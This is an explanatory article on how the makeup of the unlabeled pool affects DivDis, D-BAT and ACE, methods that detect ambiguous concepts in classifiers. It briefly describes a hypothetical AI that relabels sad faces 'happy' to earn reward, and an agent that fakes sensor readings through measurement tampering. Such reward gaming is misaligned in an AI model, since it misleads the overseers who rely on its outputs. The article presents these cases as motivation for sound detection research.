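# How the makeup of the unlabeled pool breaks disagreement-based detection of ambiguous concepts

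## Ambiguous concepts and the unlabeled pool

A classifier is a program that learns from labeled examples how to sort new inputs into categories. Sometimes the examples fit more than one way of sorting, which leaves the intended concept ambiguous. The usual check, accuracy on held-out examples from the same collection, does not reveal the problem, because every candidate concept passes it. Disagreement-based detection is a family of methods for finding these ambiguities. A developer trains several classifiers on the same labeled examples and also rewards them for giving different answers on a separate pool of unlabeled inputs. If the classifiers fit all the labels but disagree on the pool, the labels may well fit more than one concept, and a person can look at the disputed inputs and choose the intended one. Whether this works depends a great deal on what the unlabeled pool contains.

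### Cows, camels and what the labels leave open

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022), which introduced the DivDis method, gives a simple example. Suppose that every cow in a training set stands on grass and every camel on sand. One classifier could sort the pictures by animal and another by background, and both would classify every training picture correctly. But given a picture of a cow in a desert, the animal classifier would output "cow" and the background classifier "camel". Labeling one such picture is enough to show which classifier the developer wanted.

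Real datasets have the same defect. Lee and colleagues point to a chest X-ray collection in which many patients with a collapsed lung already have a chest drain, a thin tube that doctors insert to treat it. A classifier can score well on that collection by detecting drains but do worse on untreated patients, who are the ones who need a diagnosis.

Concept ambiguity occurs when two or more concepts fit the labeled training set (the source data) equally well but classify some new inputs differently. The most extreme case is complete spurious correlation, where an unintended feature predicts every source label. In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) define this case for a set of concepts C₁, …, C_F, each of which maps an input to a label, with C₁ as the intended concept. Any two concepts in the set have a correlation of exactly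 1 on the source data and less than 1 on the inputs that the classifier will receive later. Complete spurious correlation therefore leaves no exceptions in the source data, whereas most research on spurious correlations deals with a milder case in which there are a few exceptions, such as three cows on sand, that the developer can give extra weight in training.

More source data will not help either. Lee and colleagues explain why with what they call the ε-optimal set, which contains every function f whose average loss on the source distribution, L(f), is at most ε:

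F^ε = { f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ ε }

For small ε, any two members of this set give nearly the same predictions on source inputs, so a source sample of any size gives no reason to prefer one member to another. When the spurious correlation is complete, the background classifier belongs to the set even at ε = 0.

Inputs from a different source can distinguish the candidate concepts. The unlabeled pool is a set of such inputs, usually collected where the classifier will be used. A decorrelating example is a pool input on which the candidate concepts give different labels, like the cow in the desert. A head is one of the classifiers that the developer trains together. It can be an output layer on a shared network or a complete model of its own.

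### The four cells and the mix rate

Two concepts with two labels each divide any pool into four cells. Write 1 for "cow" and 0 for "camel", and put the animal concept's label before the background concept's. A pool of 1,000 images might then look like this:

| | Grass | Sand |
|---|---|---|
| Cow (animal concept: 1) | (1,1): 450 images | (1,0): 50 images |
| Camel (animal concept: 0) | (0,1): 50 images | (0,0): 450 images |

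All the source data lie in the cells (1,1) and (0,0). The cells (1,0) and (0,1) are the disagreement groups, and each contains the pool inputs with one pattern of conflicting labels. The mix rate, r, is the share of the pool that falls into any disagreement group, here (50 + 50) / 1,000 = 0.1. Each group also has its own rate, here 0.05. For more than two concepts, Daniels and colleagues define r as the probability that at least two of them differ on a random pool input. With F concepts there are 2^F − 2 possible disagreement groups, so three concepts have six.

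The value of r does not show how the disagreement images are split between the two groups. A pool with 100 cows on sand and no camels on grass also has r = 0.1, although one of its disagreement groups is empty. The value also depends on which two concepts are compared. If every cow in the source data and in the pool wore an ear tag and no camel did, the same 1,000 images would have r = 0.1 for animal against background and r = 0 for animal against ear tag. The developer cannot calculate r from the unlabeled pool alone, because filling in the table requires the missing labels.

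Some papers instead report the share of a dataset on which the intended concept and the spurious one agree. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) calls this the spurious ratio. For two concepts, the mix rate is r = 1 − spurious ratio, so the pool in the table has a spurious ratio of 0.9. At a spurious ratio of 1 (r = 0), the pool repeats the correlation in the source data. At 0.5 (r = 0.5), the background carries no information about the animal if the four cells are also equal in size. At 0 (r = 1), every image shows a cow on sand or a camel on grass. The mix rate is more convenient because it directly gives the share of informative images. It is easy to confuse with the "mix ratio" of Lee and colleagues, which is also written r but describes the source data.

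### What the pool does

The pool serves two purposes, and the first is to make the heads differ during training. Nothing in the source data pushes two heads to differ, so the developer adds a diversification loss, a part of the training objective that rewards heads for differing on the pool. The heads have little room to differ on a cow on grass, because it resembles source pictures that both must label "cow". On a cow in the desert, one head can respond to the animal and the other to the background without losing accuracy on the source data. Over many such pictures, training can turn one head into an animal classifier and the other into a background classifier.

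The pool also determines which ambiguities can be detected. Lee and colleagues treat two functions as equivalent if they agree on every pool input, even if they differ on other inputs. Stuart Armstrong, whose research led to the ACE method, gives an example in AXRP's podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). He describes images that show one handwritten digit above another, always two zeros or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but the upper left curve of a single zero would also be enough to sort the images, and so would hundreds of other fragments. A pool with many images of a zero above a one, or a one above a zero, would separate the top digit from the bottom digit, while a pool of digits with mismatched left and right halves would separate other features.

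After training, the pool also supplies the inputs that a person labels to choose between the heads. DivDis ranks the pool inputs by how much the heads' predictions differ. A person labels the top few, and the developer keeps the head that gets most of them right. Labeling random inputs is possible but wasteful. In the pool above, only one image in ten can separate the concepts, so 16 random picks (Lee and colleagues normally allow 16 labels) would miss all of the useful ones nearly one time in five. Lee and colleagues also suggest a way to choose a head without labeling any pool inputs, in which a person looks at heat maps of source images that mark the region each head relies on and sees which head uses the right part of the picture.

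A person may need to see only a few images to tell two hypotheses apart. In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman re-created an apocryphal story about a tank detector that had learned to detect the weather instead of tanks. Their source images showed tanks on bright days and empty forests on dark days, and their unlabeled images had a weaker version of that bias. Their method produced a second hypothesis about what the labels meant. The two images on which the hypotheses disagreed most, one in each direction, were enough to show that one hypothesis relied on brightness and the other on tanks. Aligned AI, the company behind this work, points out that when a person says which hypothesis is right for such an image, the answer gives information about what the classifier is for, as well as the information about the one image that an ordinary label gives.

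Without decorrelating examples in the unlabeled pool, both training and head selection fail. Training cannot reward the heads for separating the relevant concepts, and there is no image a person could label to choose between them. Benoit and colleagues consider training the more critical stage, with good reason, because a person can only choose among the heads that exist. If no head has learned the animal concept, later labels will not add it.

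### Why an ordinary ensemble falls short

Training an ensemble, meaning several networks trained separately from different random starting points, would be simpler, but its members may differ too little because of simplicity bias. When several features predict the labels, training tends to favor the simplest. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) observe in *Agree to Disagree*, which introduced the method D-BAT, that this bias limits how diverse the predictors can be. Grass and sand differ in color, which is easier to learn than the shape of an animal, so every member of an ensemble would probably classify by background.

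Shah and colleagues, in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), tested this with images made of two halves, a handwritten digit and a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one always with a truck, so either half was enough to predict the label. They tried larger networks, regularization, adversarial training and ensembles, but in every case the predictions depended entirely on the digit, and swapping the photograph for another did not change them. With a bias this extreme, the members of an ensemble learn essentially the same decision boundary. Ensembles helped somewhat when the data had several equally simple features, because networks with different random starts then learned different ones.

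*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) qualifies the result of the experiment with digits and photographs. When the analysis keeps only the top-ranked components of what a network has learned, the network does respond to the photograph. Some information about the harder feature may therefore survive inside a network. But an ordinary ensemble provides only its members' final predictions, and this information is of little use to someone comparing those.

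*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that a two-layer network can learn a shortcut instead of the true rule. Each input is a list of d values, each +1 or −1. The true label depends on whether the first two values match, and neither value alone predicts it. The third value is the shortcut, which equals the label except in a share λ of the examples. The network learns the shortcut first, exponentially fast, and the shortcut's growth holds back learning of the true rule. If λ shrinks toward zero quickly enough as d grows, the network ends up right on nearly all inputs where the shortcut holds and wrong on nearly all where it fails, even with about as much data as it would need to learn the true rule if there were no shortcut. The theorem holds with probability close to 1 over random starts, so ten such networks would very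 likely all learn the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true rule when the share of exceptions is constant, but under complete spurious correlation there are no exceptions to learn from.

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (2023) reviews earlier work that found varying the architecture does not stop an ensemble from relying on the shortcut either. Methods that diversify predictions can prevent this, but only if they have unlabeled samples at least partly free of the shortcut.

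### Missed and false ambiguity

A detector of this kind can make two kinds of error. In missed ambiguity, the heads agree although the concept is ambiguous. For example, both call the cows on sand "camel", so no person is asked about them and the background classifier is deployed. In false ambiguity, the heads disagree on inputs where the competing concepts agree, for instance when one head calls some of the 450 cows on grass camels. Lee and colleagues describe an extreme version in which a classifier is paired with an "adversary" that gives the opposite answer on every pool input. Both rely on the same features, so their disagreement is not evidence about what the labels meant.

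False ambiguity at best wastes a person's time. At worst, neither head matches a concept that a person would recognize, and labeling only selects the better of two poor classifiers. Both errors can occur at once if two heads differ on cows on grass but agree on every cow on sand. The total amount of disagreement is therefore a weak signal by itself, because it also matters which cells the disagreement falls in.

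### Where the methods came from

DivDis, by Lee and colleagues at Stanford, and D-BAT, by Pagliardini and colleagues at EPFL, both appeared in February 2022, and each paper mentions the other as parallel work. Lee and colleagues started from the problem of datasets that underspecify the task. D-BAT grew out of the theory of domain adaptation, which covers how to adapt a model from one data distribution to another. Pagliardini and colleagues also wanted an ensemble whose predictions are uncertain where its members disagree.

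ACE, short for Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, grew out of AI safety research. Armstrong uses "model splintering" for the breakdown of the features used to define a goal, and "concept extrapolation" for extending the goal past that breakdown. His series of posts, *Concept Extrapolation*, assumes that training data are always insufficient. In 2022 Aligned AI published HappyFaces, a benchmark of smiling faces with the word "HAPPY" written across them and unsmiling faces with the word "SAD". Its unlabeled images also include the mismatched combinations, and the company already called their share the mix rate. Daniels and colleagues published the full method in 2025. All three methods train heads to disagree on the pool, but they require different amounts of disagreement, so a given mix rate can suit one and not another.

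A classifier that only ever saw cows on grass could identify them by the background without doing harm. The ambiguity matters once conditions change. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) used an early version of ACE on a video game whose training levels always place a coin at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go right" earn identical rewards. On levels with the coin elsewhere, an agent with standard training ran past it and, in one case, kept jumping against the right-hand wall. The agent still played skillfully but pursued the wrong goal, a failure known as goal misgeneralization.

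Armstrong also worries about systems that break the correlation themselves. In the interview, he imagines an AI that earns reward for images of happy people while every image's caption matches the face. The AI then gains the ability to write captions and labels sad faces "happy". No training set from before that point could have included such images.

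## What DivDis, D-BAT and ACE each assume about the pool

DivDis, D-BAT and ACE all minimize a sum of two losses. The source loss penalizes each head for wrong answers on the labeled examples. The diversification loss depends only on the heads' predictions for the pool, and a weight α sets how much it counts:

total loss = source loss + α × diversification loss

The methods differ mainly in the diversification loss. Each method's loss is lowest when the heads disagree in a particular pattern. If one head matches the animal concept and the other matches the background concept, they produce that pattern only if the pool has the right share of cows on sand and camels on grass, so choosing a loss also means assuming something about the pool. In the formulas below, p₁(y) and p₂(y) are the probabilities that heads 1 and 2 give to label y for one pool input, and ln is the natural logarithm, so results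 are in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

### DivDis: independent predictions

In DivDis, the heads share one network that turns an image into a list of features. Each head is a small output layer that turns those features into label probabilities. At every training step, Lee and colleagues compute the source loss on a batch of source data and the diversification loss on a batch of pool inputs.

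The main part of that loss is mutual information, a measure of how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. For each pair of labels a and b, the program averages p₁(a) × p₂(b) over the pool batch to get a joint probability P(a,b). It also averages each head's own probabilities to get P₁(a) and P₂(b). Then

MI = Σ P(a,b) × ln[ P(a,b) / (P₁(a) × P₂(b)) ]

with the sum running over all pairs of labels. The result is zero when the heads are independent, so that knowing head 1 answered "cow" does not change the chance that head 2 did. For two heads that each answer "cow" half the time, it peaks at ln 2, about 0.693 nats. It does so when they always agree and also when they always disagree, because in both cases one answer gives away the other. Lee and colleagues wanted this property, because an "adversary" that reverses another head's every answer then gets the same high loss as an exact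 copy.

A head that predicts "cow" for the whole pool is also independent of every other head, because its prediction never varies. To exclude such heads, Lee and colleagues add an optional label-balance term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between a head's average prediction on the pool and an expected label distribution, which is zero when the two match and grows as they differ more. A developer who expects similar label frequencies in the source data and the pool can use those of the source data. DivDis therefore assumes that the competing concepts are independent in the pool and that the developer knows roughly how common each label is there. Errors in the expected frequencies seem to do little harm, at least on the one bird dataset where Lee and colleagues varied them.

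Neither term penalizes a head that outputs 50% "cow" for every pool image, because its mutual information with any other head is zero and its average prediction is balanced. Daniels and colleagues list the method's failure to encourage confident predictions among its weaknesses.

On a toy task with points in a plane, the heads learned similar boundaries for about the first 100 steps, while the source loss fell and the mutual information rose. After that, both fell and the boundaries separated.

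If the developer later chooses a head by labeling random pool inputs instead of the most disputed ones, the number of labels needed depends heavily on the mix rate. Lee and colleagues prove that

m = 2(ln 2N − ln δ) / Δ²

random labels are enough to find the best of N heads with probability 1 − δ, where Δ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the runner-up. If two heads match the two concepts perfectly, Δ is the mix rate. For 95% certainty the formula then gives 36 labels at r = 0.5 and 877 at r = 0.1. This is a generous bound. Between two perfect heads a single decorrelating example settles the matter, and 29 random labels include at least one with 95% probability at r = 0.1. Real heads make other errors too, so the number needed probably lies somewhere in between.

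### D-BAT: opposite predictions

Pagliardini and colleagues reason from a worst case. Suppose that head 1 has learned the background. Nobody can measure its error on the pool without the intended labels, but the intended concept must be one of the functions that fit the source data. The error therefore cannot exceed the largest disagreement between head 1 and any such function:

error of h₁ on the pool ≤ max disagreement(h₁, h₂), over all h₂ that fit the source data

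D-BAT trains head 2 to approximate the function that reaches this maximum. The bound is tight only if the intended concept is the worst case. In the pool with r = 0.1, the animal and background concepts differ on one image in ten, but a flexible network may be able to fit the source data and differ from head 1 on many more. So the method already assumes, before any choice of formula, that decorrelating examples fill the pool.

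Each head is a complete network. Head 1 learns from the source data in the ordinary way and then stays fixed. Head 2 learns from the same source data and, for each pool input, from the loss

A = −ln[ p₁(0) × p₂(1) + p₁(1) × p₂(0) ]

The expression in brackets is the probability that the two heads give different answers if each answer is drawn at random from that head's predicted probabilities. When both heads are 99% sure of the same label, the bracket is 2 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0198 and the loss is 3.92. When they are 99% sure of opposite labels, the bracket is 0.9802 and the loss is 0.02. For a third or fourth head, the method averages the loss over all earlier heads. With more than two classes, it compares one head's predicted class with all the other classes combined.

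Pagliardini and colleagues also tried training both heads at once, but found this unstable and prone to losing the simplest solution, which may be the right one. Sequential training, however, depends on head 1 learning a single concept, because head 2 learns to oppose whatever head 1 learned. Daniels and colleagues point out that when neither concept is much simpler than the other, head 1's boundary tends to cut through the disagreement groups instead of following one concept. Opposing such a mixture does not isolate the other concept, which they say explains D-BAT's poor results on some datasets.

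The weight α ranged from 1 down to 10⁻⁶ in the original experiments. Pagliardini and colleagues preferred small values when the pool resembled the source data, because a large weight on disagreement could force head 2 into errors on inputs that head 1 got right. Lowering α limits the harm from a pool that does not fit the loss.

### ACE: disagreement on a chosen share

ACE applies its diversification loss only to the pool inputs on which the heads already differ most. The developer supplies a lower bound r̄ on the mix rate, which can come from knowledge of the task or from tests on the pool. With two heads, a training step then has four parts:

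1. For every input in the pool batch, compute the probability of each disagreement group: p₁(0) × p₂(1) for group (0,1) and p₁(1) × p₂(0) for group (1,0).
2. In each group, select the k inputs with the highest probability. Here k is the batch size times the group's share of the bound, rounded down, and the default share is r̄/2.
3. Treat the group's labels as if they were true labels for the selected inputs. These are pseudo-labels. For group (0,1) the loss is the average of −ln p₁(0) − ln p₂(1).
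4. Update the heads, leaving all other pool inputs out of the diversification loss, and make a new selection in the next batch.

If the 1,000 images of cows and camels formed a single batch, a bound of 0.1 would give k = 50 for each group. Suppose head 1 gives a cow on sand a 20% chance of being a cow, and head 2, which responds slightly more to the animal, gives it 30%. Both heads would call it a camel. But its probability for group (0,1) is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, while a cow on grass that both heads call a cow with 98% confidence has a probability of only about 0.02. The cow on sand is therefore likely to be among the 50 images selected, and training then pushes head 1 toward "camel" and head 2 toward "cow" for that image. In this way, small accidental differences between the heads grow into separate concepts. Daniels and colleagues raise the bound gradually from zero to r̄ during training,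 so that early selections contain only the clearest cases.

Pseudo-labels also push the heads toward confident answers, which moves their boundaries away from regions with many inputs. This helps if the boundaries of human concepts lie where inputs are sparse, as Daniels and colleagues explicitly assume.

The method also assumes an equal split between the groups, and two variants relax this. A developer who knows that a group is empty can leave it out. Daniels and colleagues did this for measurement tampering, where an AI agent may fake the sensor readings that indicate a good outcome. In their data, the agent never tampered when the outcome really was good, so only one of the two disagreement groups could occur. A developer who knows only that the groups may be unequal can instead pool the candidates from both groups and select the r̄ × N input-group combinations with the highest probability,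 where N is the number of inputs. Daniels and colleagues call this the group aggregated loss.

### When the correct pair has the lowest loss

Daniels and colleagues use proper scoring rules, an idea from statistics, to compare the three losses. A scoring rule measures how well a predicted distribution approximates the true one, and it is proper if no prediction scores better than the truth. Here the prediction is a pair of heads, and the truth is the correct pair, in which one head labels every pool input by animal and the other labels it by background, both with complete certainty. Under complete spurious correlation, the correct pair has zero source loss, so they only need to find the mix rates at which it also has the lowest possible diversification loss. The proofs cover two concepts with two labels each.

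For DivDis, let p be the share of the pool that the animal concept labels "cow", q the share that the background concept labels "cow", and s the share that both do. The concepts then disagree on a share r = p + q − 2s. Mutual information reaches its minimum of zero exactly when the concepts are independent, which means s = pq. Substituting this gives the only mix rate at which DivDis is proper:

r* = p + q − 2pq = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

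The converse holds too, because p, q and r together determine all four cells of the table. If both labels are equally common under both concepts, r* is 0.5.

D-BAT's loss is zero only when the heads are certain of opposite labels on every pool input. The correct pair of heads meets this condition only at r = 1. A single cow on grass in the pool makes that pair's loss infinite, because the bracket in the formula becomes zero.

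In ACE, the correct pair gives probability 1 to every true member of a disagreement group. The loss is zero if each group is at least as large as its bound, because all selected inputs are then true members. If a group is smaller than its bound, the selection must include an input with a wrong pseudo-label, which makes the loss positive. ACE is therefore proper at every mix rate for which the group bounds hold.

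Minimizing the loss can find the correct pair only if the loss is a proper scoring rule. Otherwise some other pair scores better, and a perfect search returns that pair. Properness is not sufficient, though, because other pairs can tie with the correct one. Daniels and colleagues give the example of training on the source data with no diversification loss. This is proper, but two copies of the background classifier have zero loss, just as the correct pair does. Only a strictly proper rule, under which every other pair scores worse than the correct one, excludes such ties.

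ACE approaches plain training as its bound approaches zero, so a very cautious bound keeps the loss proper but makes it uninformative. The aggregated version allows another kind of tie. Suppose one head answers "cow" if it detects a cow or grass, and another answers "cow" only if it detects both. They fit all the source data and disagree on every decorrelating example, but always in the same direction, with the first answering "cow" and the second not. If each direction of disagreement had its own bound, the empty group would raise the loss. The aggregated loss is as low for this pair as for the correct one, although neither head classifies the animal.

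The proof for ACE also treats the pool as one fixed set, while training uses batches. Daniels and colleagues used batches of 64 pool inputs for images and text. With a bound of 0.1 split evenly, k is 3. If the true rate of each group is exactly 0.05, about 37% of random batches contain fewer than three members of a given group, so at least one pseudo-label in those batches must be wrong. Setting the bound somewhat below the true mix rate leaves a margin for this variation between batches.

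### The losses in numbers

For balanced labels, the mutual information of the correct pair is ln 2 − H(r), where H(r) = −r ln r − (1 − r) ln(1 − r) is the entropy of an event with probability r. The table lists this with the correct pair's other losses. The D-BAT and ACE columns assume 99% confidence in every answer, and the ACE columns sum over two equal groups. The losses have different scales, so they can only be compared within a column.

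| Mix rate | DivDis | D-BAT | ACE, bound 0.1 | ACE, bound 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.368 | 3.53 | 0.04 | 7.39 |
| 0.25 | 0.131 | 2.95 | 0.04 | 4.64 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 1.97 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.75 | 0.131 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1.00 | 0.693 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Under DivDis, the correct pair of heads has the same loss at a mix rate r of 0.25 as at 0.75, and at r = 1 it does as badly as two identical heads. Under D-BAT, the correct pair's loss falls steadily as r rises. However, a second head that outputs 50% for every pool input has a loss of 0.693 at any mix rate, which is lower than the correct pair's loss until r is about 0.83. ACE with a bound of 0.5 is unsuitable when r is below 0.5, and above 0.5 r makes no difference.

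In the pool with 100 decorrelating images out of 1,000, the concepts agree on the other 900, and any disagreement between heads on those images is false ambiguity. DivDis's two heads, if balanced, reach zero mutual information when they disagree on 500 images, so they would have to disagree on 400 where the concepts agree. D-BAT's lowest loss requires disagreement on all 900. With a bound of 0.5, ACE selects 250 images for each group, of which only 50 are true members, so it also produces 400 false disagreements. With a bound of 0.1, it produces none.

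### How far the source loss protects the heads

The propositions apply to the diversification loss alone and assume the heads can give each pool input any label. In training, the source loss also constrains the heads' labels on pool inputs that the network cannot distinguish from source inputs.

A simplified case shows how much this can help. Suppose that head 2 of D-BAT only distinguishes the four cells of the table, that head 1 is a perfect background classifier, and that both datasets have balanced labels. On cows on grass, the source loss pushes head 2 toward "cow" and the pool loss pushes it toward "camel". Minimizing the weighted sum gives

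p₂(cow) = 1 / (1 + α(1 − r))

At r = 0.1 and α = 0.1, this probability is 0.92, so head 2 still labels cows on grass correctly. Cows on sand have no source loss to counteract the disagreement, so head 2 predicts "cow" for them too. It has learned the animal concept with an improper loss. With α = 10, the probability drops to 0.1, and head 2 mislabels its own source data.

DivDis benefits in the same way when the mix rate is low. If the heads must label all 900 agreeing images following the pattern in the source data, their labels can vary only on the 100 decorrelating images, and no labeling of those gives lower mutual information than the correct pair's 0.368.

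An improper loss therefore causes harm mainly when the heads can distinguish pool inputs from source inputs, as those of large networks often can. Pagliardini and colleagues observed that high-capacity models can disagree on the pool without using different features to classify the source data, so they used a smaller α for such models. But when Benoit and colleagues tuned α, they could not recover the accuracy lost to a mismatched pool.

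### Unequal label frequencies

The value r* = 0.5 for DivDis depends on balanced labels. If 90% of the pool images show cows and 90% have a grass background, independent concepts disagree on only 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the images, so r* is 0.18. If either concept splits the pool evenly, r* is 0.5 however common the other is. In the version of the Waterbirds dataset with complete spurious correlation, one kind of bird makes up 79% of the pool but the backgrounds are evenly split, so r* is 0.5. Lee and colleagues arranged a similar balance for chest X-rays by sampling a pool in which images with and without a drain were equally common. This fixes r* at 0.5, but the mix rate still depends on which patients have the drains.

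Daniels and colleagues computed r* for two less balanced datasets at each mix rate in their experiments. CelebA-CC contains photographs of celebrities. The intended concept is hair color, the unintended one is gender, and the source data include only blond women and dark-haired men. Multi-NLI-CC-Binary contains pairs of sentences. The intended concept is whether the sentences contradict each other, and the unintended one is whether they contain negation words such as "never".

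| Actual mix rate | r* on CelebA-CC | r* on Multi-NLI-CC-Binary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

The target moves because the two disagreement groups are so unequal, with 49 dark-haired women for every blond man in the CelebA-CC pool. As the mix rate rises, dark-haired women make up most of the pool, so both the hair and gender labels become nearly constant and carry little information about each other. At r = 1 the mutual information of the correct pair is 0.098 nats, compared with 0.693 in a balanced pool. A high mix rate should therefore hurt DivDis much less on CelebA-CC than the r = 0.5 rule suggests, but the mismatch remains at low mix rates.

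The label-balance term can undo this advantage. If the developer expects equal label frequencies, a head that puts 98% of the pool in one class has a divergence of 0.595 nats. The proposition about DivDis leaves this term out, so the correct pair may not minimize the full DivDis objective even when r = r*.

Unequal group sizes also affect ACE. At r = 0.5, an overall bound of 0.1 is very safe, but blond men are only 1% of the CelebA-CC pool. Splitting the bound evenly sets a bound of 0.05 for this group, which exceeds its rate of 0.01, so the loss is no longer proper. Daniels and colleagues therefore used the aggregated loss on their unbalanced datasets.

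### Rotating boundaries on a square

Benoit and colleagues proved how the mismatch affects a classifier in a simple case. The inputs are points in a square centered at the origin, and every classifier is a straight line through the center. The intended concept separates right from left with a vertical line, and the unintended concept separates bottom from top with a horizontal line. All the source data lie in the upper left and lower right quarters, where the concepts agree. Decorrelating examples fill the other two quarters.

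Head 1 has learned the horizontal line. The pool always covers the two decorrelating quarters and a strip of each agreeing quarter. Widening the strips lowers the mix rate from 1 to 0.5. The proof is for DivDis-Seq, a version of DivDis that Benoit and colleagues made for the comparison. It trains its heads one after another, as D-BAT does.

To be independent of head 1, head 2 must disagree with it on exactly half the pool. Its line then makes an angle with the horizontal of

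β = 90° − arctan(2 − 1/r)

At r = 1 the angle is 45°. The line runs diagonally through the decorrelating quarters, so head 2 mislabels half the points in them, although it classifies all the source data correctly. At r = 0.75 the angle is about 56° and head 2 mislabels a third of those points. The line becomes vertical only at r = 0.5, where head 2 is the intended classifier.

D-BAT behaves in the opposite way. At r = 1, the only two lines that disagree with head 1 on the whole pool are the vertical one and the horizontal one with its labels swapped. Only the vertical line fits the source data, so D-BAT finds the intended concept. At r = 0.5, the pool contains points from all four quarters, and only the swapped horizontal line disagrees with head 1 on all of them. Under the proof's assumption that predictions are completely certain, D-BAT selects this line even though it gets every source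 point wrong, because a single pool point where the heads agree would add an infinite penalty that no choice of α can outweigh.

Proposition 1 in the main text describes a gradual rotation for both methods as the pool changes. For D-BAT, however, the proof shows a jump to the swapped line as soon as the pool includes any strip of the agreeing quarters. The gradual rotation comes from the experiments, in which the pool was a finite sample of 5,000 points and the classifiers were not completely certain. Replacing the straight lines with a small neural network led to the same conclusions. Benoit and colleagues have no proof for the original DivDis, which trains its heads together, but in their experiments it found both concepts at r = 0.5 and missed the intended one at r = 1.

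The proposition doesn't cover mix rates below 0.5, which are likely to be common in deployment. The geometry suggests that DivDis-Seq will do well there. A line that fits the source data can turn no further than the vertical, where it disagrees with head 1 on a share r of the pool. When r is below 0.5, this is as close to independence as such a line can get, and the intended classifier is still the best choice. If accuracy still falls at low mix rates on real image datasets, the cause is probably something a network can do but a straight line can't, such as treating pool inputs differently from source inputs.

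### Two pools behind one dispute

Pagliardini and colleagues give their own theorem (Theorem 3.1) about when D-BAT works. Each example has a color C, a shape S and a label Y, each equal to 0 or 1. In the source data, all three are always equal. Under the theorem, if head 1 has learned to predict the label from color alone, head 2 will predict it from shape alone.

The proof is short. It gives weight ½ to pool inputs with C = 1 and S = 0, and weight ½ to those with C = 0 and S = 1. The D-BAT loss becomes

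½ × [ −ln p₂(0 | C=1, S=0) − ln p₂(1 | C=0, S=1) ]

which is lowest when head 2 answers 0 for the first combination and 1 for the second, exactly as the shape dictates. Inputs on which color and shape agree have no weight at all, so the proof covers a pool with r = 1. The theorem's wording is looser. It describes a pool spread uniformly over all combinations of C, S and Y that never occur in the source data, and two of those six combinations have equal color and shape with the opposite label. Read literally, that is a pool with r = 2/3, on which a head that fits the source data with complete certainty would have an infinite loss.

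After the theorem, Pagliardini and colleagues say they expect D-BAT to learn varied features as long as the pool contains features in different combinations. This condition is much weaker than the one in the proof. The four-cell calculation suggests that it may well be enough when α is small, but the theorem does not establish this.

The same difference explains why the two groups disagree about mutual information. Pagliardini and colleagues call it "theoretically the wrong measure". To support this, they take Lee and colleagues' square task, fix head 1 as the horizontal line, and compare candidates for head 2. Maximizing disagreement selects the vertical line and minimizing mutual information selects the diagonal, as Benoit and colleagues later proved for r = 1. But Pagliardini and colleagues drew their pool only from the two decorrelating quarters. Lee and colleagues had spread theirs evenly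 over all four, which gives r = 0.5 and leaves the horizontal and vertical lines with no mutual information.

Pagliardini and colleagues also object that mutual information is a property of the whole pool and needs most of it for a good estimate, whereas their loss is a sum over single inputs. This practical objection seems less serious. With confident predictions and a batch of 64, two independent heads would show an average mutual information of about 0.008 nats by chance, which is small compared with the correct pair's 0.368 nats at a mix rate of 0.1.

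## Measured accuracy as the share of decorrelating examples changes

According to the loss formulas, D-BAT should do best when every pool input is a decorrelating example, DivDis when the competing concepts are independent in the pool, and ACE when the mix rate is at least as high as its bound. These predictions can be checked directly by holding the labeled data fixed and changing only the pool, as Benoit and colleagues did for DivDis and D-BAT and Daniels and colleagues later did for all three methods. In both studies, the best mix rates were close to the predicted ones, but the accuracy lost to a mismatched pool ranged from under 2 percentage points on one dataset to as many as 30 on another.

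### Digits paired with photographs and clothes

Benoit and colleagues used MNIST-CIFAR, a dataset on which Shah and colleagues had tested simplicity bias. Each image combines a handwritten digit with a photograph. In the source data, zeros always appear with cars and ones with trucks. The intended label is based on the photograph, and the digit is the shortcut. MNIST-FashionMNIST replaces the photographs with small pictures of coats and dresses.

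To make a pool with mix rate r, they took equal numbers of digits and photographs in random order. They paired a share 1 − r as in the source data and the remaining share r the opposite way, zeros with trucks and ones with cars. Both labels stay about equally common under both concepts, so the preferred rate for DivDis is 0.5. They trained LeNet, a small image network from the 1990s, and tested it on separate images in which the digit carried no information about the photograph. A classifier that uses only the digit scores 50%. They reported the best head's accuracy, assuming that a person would later select that head.

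On both datasets, D-BAT was most accurate at r = 1, while DivDis and its sequential version, DivDis-Seq, were most accurate at r = 0.5. Accuracy fell by up to 30 points at other values of r. Lee and colleagues measured just over 75% for DivDis on MNIST-CIFAR with a balanced pool, so a 30-point drop from there would make it no better than chance.

Some of the decline would happen with any loss. As r approaches 0, every method falls to chance because the pool runs out of images that separate the digit from the photograph. But accuracy was already falling as r dropped from 0.5 toward 0. For DivDis-Seq, this differs from the case of straight lines on a square, where the intended classifier should remain the best choice at low mix rates. The networks must have found other ways to lower the loss, or learned too little from so few informative images.

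Benoit and colleagues repeated the test on the celebrity photographs of CelebA-CC and report average test accuracy at three mix rates:

| Mix rate | D-BAT | DivDis-Seq |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.6% | 73.2% |
| 0.5 | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 1 | 84.6% | 84.8% |

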